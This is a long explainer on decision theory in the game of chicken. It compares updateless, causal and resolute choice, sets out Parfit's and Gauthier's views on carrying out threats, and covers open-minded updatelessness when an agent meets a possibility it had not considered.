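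Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who has written about races to commit, replies that although a blindfolded Bob can't see Alice, she can still see him. Bob has in effect committed himself to acting on what he already believes, in the hope that she will notice and adapt. If he is going to dare, she does better to yield once she notices the blindfold, but if she doesn't notice and stays firm, they crash. The blindfold weakens her commitment, but Bob has to make her aware of it, just as she would have had to make him aware of the missing steering wheel.

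A blindfold helps Bob only if it changes what Alice does. Suppose a share *f* of players are firm and the rest yield, regardless of whether Bob looks. If he looks and sees each player's policy perfectly, he swerves against the firm players and dares against the others, for an average of −*f*. If he doesn't look, he averages −10*f* by always daring or −1 by always swerving, and neither is better than −*f*. Looking is worth the most to him, 0.9, when one player in ten is firm, and nothing when he is already certain of Alice's policy.

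If Bob has to pay to look, he may also decline because the information isn't worth the price. At a price of 0.09, he should look only if he thinks that between 1% and 91% of players are firm. If he thinks fewer than 1% are firm, he dares without looking.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse what happens when both players anticipate this. In their model, one player can pay to learn the other's action and then makes the best response to it. If someone subsidises the simulation enough that he gains from running it even when he learns nothing, he always simulates and the other player becomes the leader. In chicken, this eliminates the equilibrium that the simulator would win and the one in which both players randomize. With the payoffs used here, the change can't benefit him, because he ends up with −1, compared with 0 in the equilibrium he would have won and about −0.53 in the randomized one. Kovařík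 and colleagues say that the effect could be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium he would otherwise have reached, but they are discussing several games at once.

If simulating Alice takes Bob any effort, there is still an equilibrium in which she yields. He expects her to yield, so he would learn nothing by simulating her and drives straight. She expects him not to simulate her, so a firm policy wouldn't influence him and would only make her crash. The equilibrium in which she is firm and he swerves survives for the same reason, so prediction alone doesn't determine who wins.

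Morgan and Vardy (2013) find an even stronger effect in many standard leader-follower games. If the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, the players' equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he couldn't observe it. For chicken, this would mean a return to the original game, which either player might win. They also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they sometimes choose a worse move by mistake. A firm Alice may therefore do better against opponents who observe her move even when they don't strictly need to.

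### Would a weaker threat be enough?

Alice could also randomize her reply. Suppose she always dares if Bob swerves, but dares with a probability of 11% if he dares. A predictor who knows these odds expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he still swerves. Against a committed opponent, Alice now averages −1.99 instead of −10. If the predictors are perfect, this policy beats yielding as long as no more than about half of her opponents are committed, compared with a tenth if she always dares.

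This works only if Bob knows the odds but not how the random draw will come out. If he can foresee the draw, he dares in the 89% of games in which Alice would swerve, and she averages −0.89 against him instead of 0. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) model a simulator that learns the probabilities built into another player's program but not which action it will draw. They prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if players must give up some payoff to simulate, so Alice still can't be sure that Bob will simulate her.

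They also prove that if the simulated player sees the other's move before replying, as Alice does, simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players than all the old ones. Their proof excludes replies that hurt both players, such as daring back, but the conclusion still holds in chicken because each player already gets 0, the highest payoff in the table, in one of the old equilibria.

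Randomizing also makes it harder for Bob to learn Alice's policy from experience. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a follower who sees a limited number of the leader's past plays and responds to his best estimate of her strategy. Suppose Alice's policy is to dare back 11% of the time, and Bob has seen ten earlier opponents dare against her. There is a 31% chance that she swerved all ten times, in which case Bob would estimate her chance of daring back at zero, and dare. If she dares back 25% of the time instead, the chance that she swerved all ten times falls to about 6%. But she then averages −3.25 against committed opponents, and even if predictors always know the odds, the policy beats yielding only if fewer than about 31% of her opponents are committed.

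## Does the agent hold firm after the other player has already dared?

Suppose one in twenty of Alice's possible opponents is committed to daring, and the other nineteen predict her perfectly. The firm policy averages −0.5 and the yielding policy −1, so an updateless Alice chooses the firm policy. If Bob then dares, he must be committed, because no predictor would dare against a firm Alice. Nothing she does will change his course, so she can swerve and get −1, or dare and get −10.

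| How Alice responds to a dare | Payoff against each of 19 predictors | Payoff against the committed opponent | Average over 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves, as the predictors expect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dares, as the predictors expect | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Swerves, although the predictors expect her to dare | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |

Alice would like to be in the bottom row, but she can't plan to be there. Perfect predictors would foresee that she would swerve, so they would dare, which would put her in the top row. But once she has seen a dare, she has no predictors left to deter. She faces one committed driver, and swerving would raise her payoff by 9.

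Under UDT, she has to crash. She chose her policy knowing that it would make her crash only against a committed opponent. If her prior had put the share of committed opponents above the one-in-ten threshold, she would have chosen a policy of yielding and would now swerve.

Her policy can still treat dares differently if they look different. If she can see whether Bob has a steering wheel, she could swerve for cars without one and dare against the rest. This would average −0.05 against the same twenty opponents. But a predictor who foresees this exception can beat her by throwing out his own wheel, and he would gain a point by doing so. The exception is worth making only if fewer than about 47% of the predictors would throw out their wheels.

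### The case for swerving

Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his example, which he called "My Slavery" when he first published it in 1984, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One of them, who always carries out his threats, uses a bomb to force the other to work for him. The victim can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses to give in whatever the consequences, because nobody who can see this disposition has any reason to threaten him.

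Then the owner of the bomb momentarily forgets that his victim now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, maintains that the refusal is irrational, even though it was rational to become a threat-ignorer. A firm Alice facing a committed Bob is in much the same position, because the disposition that has kept nineteen drivers out of her way is about to make her crash into the twentieth.

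Another of Parfit's examples shows why he denies that a useful disposition justifies the acts that come from it. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless and will soon leave. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber has already seen him take the drug, so burning them achieves nothing. If every act that results from a useful disposition is rational, this one is too, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

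Schwarz makes the point with much lower stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face a similar choice again. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table". He calls the refusal insane but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

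The best-known case of this kind is Bomb, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had expected the agent to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone else.

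A functional agent takes the left box. From her prior, that policy has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning her to death, while the policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs her $100. The left box is the better policy if she values her life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. Alice also violates it when she takes −10 when she could get −1.

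The updateless choice looks worse in Bomb than in chicken, because the agent in Bomb dies to save $100. But the bomb is also much easier to dismiss as a freak event. An agent who seemed to face it would have good reason to doubt the note, the predictor's record or her own sanity before accepting that the prediction had failed. An Alice who holds firm can't explain away a dare that way, because she chose her policy expecting one game in twenty to go like this.

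### Judging the policy in advance

The main reply is that critics judge the policy only by the cases where it does badly. If Alice were the kind of driver who relents after a dare, predictors would have dared in the other nineteen games too. Her critics compare the −10 she gets by holding firm in one game with the −1 she would get by relenting. An updateless agent compares the totals over all twenty games, which are −10 for holding firm and −20 for relenting.

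Abram Demski, a researcher on updateless theories, gives a version of this reply in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He asks anyone who poses a decision problem to say how agents come to face it, so that we can judge an agent by how well she does across everything that could have happened. Bomb takes the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but the predictor's failure rate of one in a trillion trillion implies many other cases in which the prediction is correct. Chicken already meets Demski's condition, since the problem specifies the shares of committed and predicting opponents.

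MacAskill had anticipated this standard and found it unconvincing. Suppose someone's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks judging by the prior would have her order avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. Chicken is different because the predictors' moves depend on how Alice would respond to a dare, whereas the sandwiches are the same however the customer would respond to tasting them.

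In discussing nuclear deterrence, Parfit gives a different answer to the claim that a good policy justifies the acts it requires. David Gauthier had argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis. He argues that the intention deters the attacker, and that the acts that may follow are unwelcome side effects that contribute nothing to its success.

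This separation is harder to maintain when Bob is a perfect predictor. He responds to a forecast of what Alice will do, so an intention she will abandon at the last second doesn't deter him. She could get the benefit of firmness without the crash only by swerving in a way no predictor could foresee. Parfit is still right that her crash into this Bob deters nobody. The dispute is over whether she may choose her response to him separately, given that predictors would have treated that response as her response to any dare.

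Some defenders try to avoid the problem by appealing to uncertainty about who is making the choice. If predictors forecast Alice by simulating her, an Alice who sees a dare may be inside a simulation. Suppose each predictor runs one simulation in which Bob dares, and committed opponents run none. Over twenty games, one of them against a committed opponent, a firm Alice sees nineteen simulated dares and one real one. Holding firm in a simulation gains the real Alice 1, and holding firm in the real game loses her 9. If Alice cares about the real game and can't tell which case she is in, her expected gain from holding firm is 0.95 and her expected loss is 0.45. Even an updateful Alice who is disposed to be firm therefore has reason to stay firm if fewer than one opponent in ten is committed, which is the same threshold as before.

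But this argument fails if Bob predicts Alice by studying her record or reasoning about her theory, because then she can't be a simulation. The argument also depends on what the simulation contains. One comment on MacAskill's essay points out that Bomb doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in the left box. If the simulated agent sees an empty box, she takes it, but that doesn't commit the real agent to taking a box with a bomb in it. An updateless agent would then pay the $100. Similarly, if Bob only simulates how Alice drives when nobody has dared, her response to a dare doesn't influence him, and she should swerve.

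A functional agent's choice depends even more on how the predictor works. MacAskill notes that someone could predict choices in Newcomb's problem from nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, the agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. If Bob predicts what drivers will do from where they come from, a functional Alice would yield, because she would reason that her decision makes no difference to his forecast. An updateless evidential Alice might still hold firm, if her firmness is evidence that he expects it.

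### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers distinguish three ways an agent can deal with a plan she will later want to abandon. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now and ignores the possibility that she will change her mind. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want later and considers only plans she will carry out. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and sticks to it. Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

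A naive Alice intends to dare whatever happens, but when Bob dares, she compares −1 with −10 and swerves. A sophisticated Alice knows she would do this, so she never forms the intention. Perfect predictors dare against both Alices, who each average −1. The sophisticated Alice at least isn't surprised, and she acts as she planned. She would also give up some of her payoff for a device that would bind her. If one opponent in twenty is committed, being able to throw out her steering wheel where predictors will see it is worth half a point to her.

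A resolute Alice does not use the device. She averages −0.5 and crashes into the committed driver. In this game she behaves like an updateless agent, provided she plans with the same probabilities.

Alice loses the half point only because she can't bind herself, so perhaps we shouldn't blame sophisticated choice for the loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory along these lines, arguing that it doesn't count against the theory if agents who can't bind themselves are led into disastrous sequences of choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, the sophisticated agent's inability to bind herself doesn't excuse her theory. Under Meacham's own cohesive decision theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself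 to do, so Alice holds firm at 5%.

Gauthier spent two decades arguing for a kind of resoluteness, but by the end he had given up the part that matters most for chicken. His case for keeping commitments is clearest in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. An experimenter who can read intentions accurately will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. Once she has the money, drinking gains her nothing, and Kavka thought it could not be rational. But if she expects to refuse in the morning, she can't intend at midnight to drink it.

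Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that she should drink the toxin. He imagines her spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that will release the toxin into her mouth at eight. If that were the only way to convince the experimenter, the million dollars would make it worthwhile. Making up her mind to drink would also convince the experimenter, and it would spare her the uncomfortable night. The same reasoning seems to favour a resolute Alice over one who buys a bond.

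But Gauthier distinguishes drinking the toxin from carrying out a failed threat. Someone who drinks the toxin is still better off than if she had never formed the intention, because she has the million dollars, while someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it. He therefore proposes that keeping a commitment is rational only if one still does better than one would have done without it. If a firm Alice crashes, she gets −10, whereas she would have got −1 if she had never been firm, so by this test she should swerve. Since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat, and perfect predictors dare against her.

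In earlier papers on deterrence, Gauthier had defended the opposite view, which agrees with UDT, that an agent should carry out a threat if making it was reasonable given what she knew at the time. He gave this up because, when the threat fails, she learns that making it did not serve her aims. UDT also differs from his revised view in counterfactual mugging. Alice would be $100 better off if she had never undertaken to pay, so under the revised test she refuses after seeing heads.

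Gauthier's revised view still allows threats that form part of a wider policy. His example is a company that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may cost the company more than it gains in a particular case, but it can still be rational if the policy as a whole leaves the company better off. In a series of chicken games, Alice does better than yielding by 1 each time a predictor swerves, and worse by 9 each time she crashes. If she faces nineteen predictors and one committed opponent over twenty games, she ends up 10 ahead. Gauthier could therefore accept her policy of holding firm in a long series while rejecting it in a single game.

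Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, those whose failure would lose more than everything the policy has gained or could be expected to gain. If Alice loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she needs more than 999 victories to make up for it. If the crash kills her, she can't count on any later victories. An updateless Alice would still be firm in either case if her prior probability of facing a committed opponent were low enough. Gauthier recognises that his limit may leave a rational agent unable to make a threat that would have saved her from serious misfortune.

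Parfit presses Gauthier further by supposing that being a threat-ignorer saved a man's life some years ago. The disposition has been worth having over the man's whole life, so on Gauthier's revised view it seems the man should still refuse to hand over the coconut and let the bomb kill him. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he gave in. Parfit sees no reason for the man to die out of loyalty to a disposition merely because it once helped him.

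Gauthier could instead require that Alice's disposition to hold firm still be useful when she acts. She would then swerve as soon as holding firm stopped benefiting her, even after a long run of victories. But perfect predictors would foresee this, so she would never win those victories.

### Would Alice choose the theory for herself?

A decision theory is self-recommending if an agent who follows it, and who could adopt any theory, would consider it among the acceptable choices. Suppose a sophisticated Alice can change her decision theory before she meets any of the twenty drivers, all of whom will read her afterwards. She averages −1 if she stays as she is and −0.5 if she becomes updateless, so she switches, which means her theory isn't self-recommending in this situation. If a fifth of her opponents were committed, she would gain nothing by switching, since an updateless agent would yield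 too.

However, Alice may not make herself fully updateless. If she follows causal decision theory and some drivers finished studying her yesterday, she reasons that nothing she does today can affect their forecasts. She would therefore become firm only towards drivers who study her after she changes herself. A driver who correctly predicted yesterday that she would reason this way will dare.

An updateless Alice has no reason to switch theories as long as other people respond only to what she would do. But they might also respond to which theory she follows. Schwarz imagines someone who offers functional agents only bad options and treats causal agents generously. Anyone designing an agent for that world should avoid functional decision theory, and no theory would recommend itself if people punished its followers merely for holding it.

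Even when an agent would choose to become updateless, its updateless choices may not be rational. Parfit reports an objection that Shelly Kagan made to Gauthier. Gauthier started from the standard theory, on which the rational act is the one with the best expected result for the agent. That theory recommends adopting Gauthier's own view, because people who hold it do better. Kagan pointed out that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, since the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation gives no reason to accept his view. The same objection applies to any argument for UDT that relies only on the fact that sophisticated agents would adopt it. Defenders need a further reason to measure rationality by the value of a policy in advance.

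Schwarz doubts that a designer needs an unusual decision theory. He would instead build a causal agent with different desires. A blackmail victim with a strong sense of pride may prefer to expose the blackmailer and suffer for it, so blackmailers who can predict this leave him alone. In chicken, a causal Alice would rather crash than swerve if her dislike of giving in to a dare outweighs 9 units of payoff. Her threat is credible on the standard view because she will want to carry it out. But she still crashes into committed drivers, and measured by the original payoffs she does exactly as well as the updateless Alice. Pride is also less flexible, because an updateless agent with a different prior would yield without any change in what she wants.

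### A theory of commitment instead of rational choice

Since the two sides agree on the arithmetic, they may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions, and suspects that defenders of functional decision theory are offering a procedure. He would instead apply causal decision theory to everything, including acts, dispositions and rules. On that view, Alice should become a firm driver if she can, but she acts wrongly if she then crashes into a committed Bob. This is close to Parfit's position.

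In a related proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) suggests leaving the word "rational" to academic decision theorists and treating updateless choice as a separate subject. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study when we should make our future selves act irrationally. The central idea is a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Schmied argues that everyone should make this commitment as soon as possible, since committing early is by definition beneficial in the cases it covers.

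Schmied applies this to a version of Bomb in which the safe box sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The agent is terrified and wants to take the safe box. She takes the other box out of loyalty to her past self, though she fully accepts that doing so is bad for her.

In chicken, the proposal leaves Alice's behaviour unchanged. If one opponent in twenty is committed, she would have wanted to bind herself to dare, so the great commitment requires her to dare and she crashes. If one in five is committed, she wouldn't have wanted to bind herself, so she swerves. The only likely difference concerns forecasts that Bob made before she took on the commitment. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough.

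Schmied offers the proposal mainly as a way for the two camps to agree on what to do, not as the final truth. One reader argued that the rational procedure to adopt doesn't always produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules sometimes require an act that isn't the best one available. Schmied replied that supporters of functional and updateless theories believe something stranger, that the act itself is correct, and agreed with them. Wei Dai raised a different objection in a comment on the essay. He wrote that the meaning of "rational" matters more to him than making the theory's advice palatable. He doesn't want to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational until he has ruled out an account on which we can do what is rational at all times.

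Whether Alice calls the crash rational or irrational could also affect whether she goes through with it. Gauthier holds that an agent who considers herself rational can't sincerely intend to do something that she expects to have sufficient reason not to do. If so, an Alice who thinks that crashing would be irrational can't form a firm policy of doing it just by deciding to, and a good predictor will notice. Parfit considers this too strong as a general rule, since the man who takes the drug knows that he is making himself disposed to act irrationally. But he grants that believing an act to be irrational could make it harder to become disposed to do it, and that someone might need drugs or hypnosis to get around this. An Alice who believes that UDT gives the right answer doesn't have this difficulty. Schmied's wording may therefore persuade more philosophers, but make threats less credible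 when they come from someone who accepts it.

### Would a real driver go through with it?

Alice, in the examples, follows UDT by definition, so she crashes. A real person who accepted the theory might still swerve when she saw the other car coming. Schmied treats this as an empirical question and compares her to someone who tells herself at night to get up early, and who may do so in the morning without wanting to. But people often break such resolutions, and keeping one doesn't require them to die. One reader of the essay understood the argument for holding firm and still thought that anyone who actually faced the bomb should abandon the theory.

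Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several philosophical attempts to explain how a rational agent could keep going. On some of these accounts, a driver who has settled on a policy may have good reason not to reconsider it, and then she never compares −1 with −10. This is most plausible when she has little time or when thinking again would probably lead her to a worse decision. It helps less here, because Alice knows the payoffs exactly and needs only a moment to see that swerving is better.

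According to the essay *Precommitments*, human beings can never commit themselves absolutely. But losing her nerve doesn't necessarily ruin Alice's policy, because the effect is like that of the randomized threat, except that she didn't choose to randomize. Suppose she sincerely intends to be firm but would swerve in half the games in which Bob dares. If the predictors know only those odds, they still swerve, and she averages about −0.28 over the twenty games, which is better than the −0.5 she would get with perfect nerve. If they can foresee each lapse, she averages −0.75, which is still better than the −1 of a driver who always yields.

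## What if the agent meets a possibility it had never considered?

When a firm Alice crashes into the one driver in twenty who is committed, she has already included such drivers in her prior and judged the firm policy worth the risk. Now suppose she has never thought of committed drivers. She believes that every driver she could meet will predict her perfectly, so she adopts the firm policy and expects a payoff of 0 every time, but then Bob dares.

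Bayes' rule removes the possibilities that an observation excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. If Alice's prior had given committed opponents a probability of 5%, the dare would have raised it to 100%, because a predictor never dares against a firm player. But her prior gave them zero, so the dare removes every possibility in it and leaves nothing to scale up. A less drastic surprise wouldn't help her either. If she is certain that either X or Y is true, she will stay certain of it whatever evidence she conditions on, because scaling never turns a zero into a positive number.

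An agent undergoes awareness growth when it conceives of a possibility that its prior did not contain. This differs from working out the consequences of ideas it already has. If Alice already knew about committed drivers, and then realised that they must be more common than she had assumed because the game rewards them, she would only be changing a probability. Many new ideas also make no difference to what she should do. If she has already allowed for drivers who can't turn, for example, she doesn't need to have thought of one who welds his steering column.

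Macé and colleagues assume that when Bob dares, the idea of a committed opponent occurs to Alice for the first time. Other ideas might occur to her instead, such as that Bob really swerved and she misperceived it. Macé and colleagues accept that committed drivers may be quite unlikely in a literal game of chicken. A more realistic case is a bargaining partner who turns down an offer because of a fairness principle Alice has never come across.

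### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea, keeps to her firm policy and crashes. Closed-mindedness can also leave her without instructions. If she discovers mid-game that the rules forbid the move her policy prescribes, she has to improvise, perhaps by following the permitted policy closest to the old one.

An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have started with if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the best policy under this revised prior, among those consistent with the moves she has already made.

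When Alice revises her prior to include the possibility that a driver is committed, she has to judge its probability as though she hadn't yet seen what Bob did, rather than update on his dare. Macé and colleagues give a deliberately unrealistic example in which she follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the hypotheses, and so treats half of all drivers as committed. A more careful Alice would think about how drivers come to be the way they are, and whether evolution, say, might have given some of them a preference for crashing. If she arrives at 5%, she holds firm and crashes, just as she would have if she had known about committed drivers all along. If she responded to the dare instead, she would swerve whatever probability she had arrived at, so predictors could dare her without risking a crash.

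*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* cites the usual argument for updatelessness, that an agent without it has reason to bind itself in advance. This argument isn't a reason to avoid revising the prior. If Alice had never conceived of committed opponents, she couldn't have foreseen how she would respond to discovering them, so she had no reason to bind herself against that response.

### The three histories

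In the example, Macé and colleagues treat Alice's awareness as part of her history, along with what she has seen. Her policy must then include an instruction for each of three situations.

| What Alice has seen | Opponents she has thought of | If she stays firm | If she gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob swerves | Predictors | dares | dares |
| Bob dares | Predictors | dares | dares |
| Bob dares | Predictors and committed opponents | dares | swerves |

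In this model, a dare makes Alice think of committed opponents, so she never actually faces a dare with only predictors in mind. But she imagines that situation when she plans before the game, so her policy has to cover it. Bob has known about committed opponents from the start, and if he is a predictor, he foresees her move in all three situations.

Suppose Alice's revised prior gives a driver probability *p* of being committed. Predictors swerve if she would dare even after thinking of committed opponents, and dare if she would then swerve. In the first case, she thinks of such opponents only if she meets one. Her threshold is therefore the same as if she had always known about them, and she swerves if *p* is above 1/10. If it is below 1/10, she dares, as a closed-minded agent would.

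### How a predictor can exploit the new idea

Suppose Bob is an ordinary predictor who foresees that Alice would set *p* at 20%. If he dares, she will think of committed opponents and swerve. So he dares and gets 0. Against a closed-minded Alice, he would have had to swerve and get −1.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if an opponent's best move makes the agent aware of something new, and the agent then prefers policies that do worse against that opponent than its old ones would have. The agent compares these policies using its new awareness. Alice meets both conditions, because swerving against a predictor gets her −1 and holding firm would have got her 0.

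Whether she should mind depends on how many drivers are really committed. If a fifth of them are, over twenty games an open-minded Alice loses 16 points to predictors who would have swerved if she were closed-minded, but saves 36 by avoiding four crashes. If only one driver in twenty is committed and she still sets *p* at 20%, she loses 19 points and saves 9.

Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the ex-ante optimal version, Alice always follows the policy that is best by her revised prior. In the unexploitable version, she does the same unless changing her policy would make her exploitable. In that case, she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before her awareness grew.

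When *p* is 20%, no policy in their example is both optimal and unexploitable. Alice had already chosen to dare in the situations she could imagine, so she only has to decide how to respond to a dare once she has thought of committed opponents. If she dares, no predictor can profit by making her think of them, but her expected payoff under her revised prior is −2. If she swerves, her expected payoff rises to −1, but a predictor can take a point from her. When *p* is below 10%, daring is both optimal and unexploitable.

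Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. They think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, since it can require Alice to follow a policy she now considers a mistake. She would face this problem in practice, because meeting a committed driver makes her aware that such drivers exist.

In their example, Alice must either dare or swerve with certainty, and the conflict is milder if she can randomize. Suppose that after thinking of committed opponents she would dare with a probability of 11%. That is still enough to deter predictors who know the probability but can't foresee which action she will take. She then averages about −0.40 when *p* is 20%, which is better than swerving, and no predictor can exploit this policy. She has to choose between the two standards only if she thinks more than about half of all drivers are committed.

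An open-minded Alice may still want to make herself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Open-mindedness may take more computation, she may distrust the beliefs or preferences she could later acquire, or other players may respond differently to the two kinds of agent. The third reason affects her credibility. Bob can predict a closed-minded Alice if he knows the policy she started with. If she is open-minded, he also has to foresee what ideas will occur to her and what probabilities she will give them, so he has less reason to be sure that she will hold firm.

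### Where the revised prior comes from

Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should arrive at *p*. The best-known rule for beliefs under growing awareness comes from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it takes probability from the old ones while keeping the ratios between them the same.

Suppose Alice originally thought that 90% of drivers were predictors and that the other 10% tossed a coin. Compared with yielding, the firm policy gains her 1 against a predictor and loses her 4.5 against a coin-tosser, so she was right to be firm. She now thinks of committed drivers and gives them a probability of 10%. Under the rule, predictors drop to 81% and coin-tossers to 9%, so their ratio is still nine to one. But the rule doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, and her best move depends on it. She should yield if she gives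 committed drivers more than about 4.8%.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that the rule goes wrong in some cases and that no plausible restriction would fix it. One difficulty is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. When Alice learns that some drivers weld their steering columns, she might infer that people take this game seriously and that fewer of them toss coins than she had thought. The ratio of nine to one should then change.

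*Awareness revision and belief extension* proposes to save the rule by splitting the process into two stages. The agent first decides which of her new propositions correspond to her old ones, and only then assigns probabilities. In chicken, Alice would have to decide whether by "predictors" she used to mean drivers who forecast her policy or everyone who wasn't tossing a coin. If she meant the latter, committed drivers take their probability entirely from the predictors' 90%, and the coin-tossers keep their 10%. This lowers the threshold for yielding from 4.8% to 4.5%, so in this game the debate about ratios matters much less than the probability she gives to committed drivers.

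Alice could instead leave room in her original prior for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers regard such catch-all propositions as defective, but de Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this is no reason to amend standard Bayesian theory, which she considers well suited to awareness growth. Alice could then give committed drivers part of the probability she had set aside.

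The catch-all is less help in choosing a policy, because Alice can't calculate how she would do against an opponent she hasn't imagined. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she is unaware of something. She can guess how likely she is to meet evidence she can't explain, and how good or bad that would be for her, but she can't predict what the evidence will be. If Alice guesses that unforeseen opponents would be as bad for her as committed ones, she should yield from the start whenever she thinks the probability of meeting one is above 10%. If she thinks it is lower, she starts out firm, and when Bob dares she still has to decide how to respond to the specific possibility she has just thought of.

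### Does the race to commit return?

In a discussion of the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo told Clifton that open-mindedness seemed to bring back the problem of players hurrying to commit. If Bob knows that Alice revises her prior whenever he does something she hadn't imagined, he has a reason to commit to some strange policy so that she will learn of it and adapt. She has the same reason to surprise him, so they would compete to shape each other's awareness. Kokotajlo saw little difference between this and ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten someone because they know she gives in. The victim would also have wanted to give in if she had expected the threat from the start, but this doesn't make her better off.

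Clifton answered that an open-minded Alice who swerves is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start. If she had always believed that a fifth of drivers were committed, she would have chosen to swerve, and predictors would have dared against her then too. In his view, by revising her prior she rewards other players only for making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. She can therefore keep thinking after she commits, without treating every new idea as a danger.

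This answer is convincing if Alice ends up aware of everything relevant, but less so if Bob can choose what she becomes aware of. Suppose one driver in twenty is really committed, and Alice has never considered that some drivers commit themselves, or that most who commit lose their nerve before the game. If she considered both possibilities, she would set *p* at 5%, but if she considered only the first, she would set it at 20%. Bob therefore gains by mentioning only the first. She then swerves and averages −1, when she would have averaged −0.5 if she had thought of both or neither.

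Kokotajlo accepted that a revised prior may be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs. Once Alice has allowed for a certain kind of behaviour, seeing more of it doesn't change her prior, so Bob can't surprise her with it twice. He thought this might solve part of the problem but wanted to see how much. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate what Alice learns by observation from what she learns by reasoning. An agent with limited computing power needs time to build up its hypotheses, so a race could begin before it has a good prior. Clifton agreed that nobody knows how to set priors over logical facts, but he considered this a problem for every theory that relies on such priors.

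A LessWrong user, Dagon, objected more fundamentally that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual game of chicken, because Alice wins by leaving Bob no hope that she will change her mind. In Dagon's view, Alice's probabilities already include the chance of an irrational opponent, and she can't expect to learn later that this chance is higher. Clifton replied that committed opponents needn't be irrational, and that if Alice has never considered such opponents, she has no expectation about them.

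The payoffs partly support Dagon, because giving way leaves Alice worse off overall if fewer than one driver in ten is committed. But an open-minded Alice with an accurate revised prior doesn't give way in that case. Being able to revise her policy hurts her only if she overestimates the share of committed drivers, or if predictors wrongly expect her to.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 essay by the researcher Martín Soto, also argues that an open-minded agent still faces the basic trade-off between responding to what it learns and being open to exploitation. One reader replied that if Alice knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm her, the open-minded theory can itself recommend that she stop, and that if she knows of no such reason, assuming harm would be arbitrary.

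### Learning which prior to use

Alice can have reason to revise her prior even without awareness growth, since it may have contained all the right possibilities and still been a bad guide. Abram Demski's 2024 essay *In defense of open-minded UDT* makes this point with a repeated form of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin once and then asks Alice for $100 every week, forever. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have received $10,000 for every week she would have paid. Under UDT she never stops paying, although Demski expects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

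Demski's larger worry is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes some very strange worlds. Suppose Alice's prior gives a 50% chance that she will end up in a world of lizards who richly reward updateful behaviour. To earn their reward, she would refuse to pay Omega even after learning that she lives on Earth.

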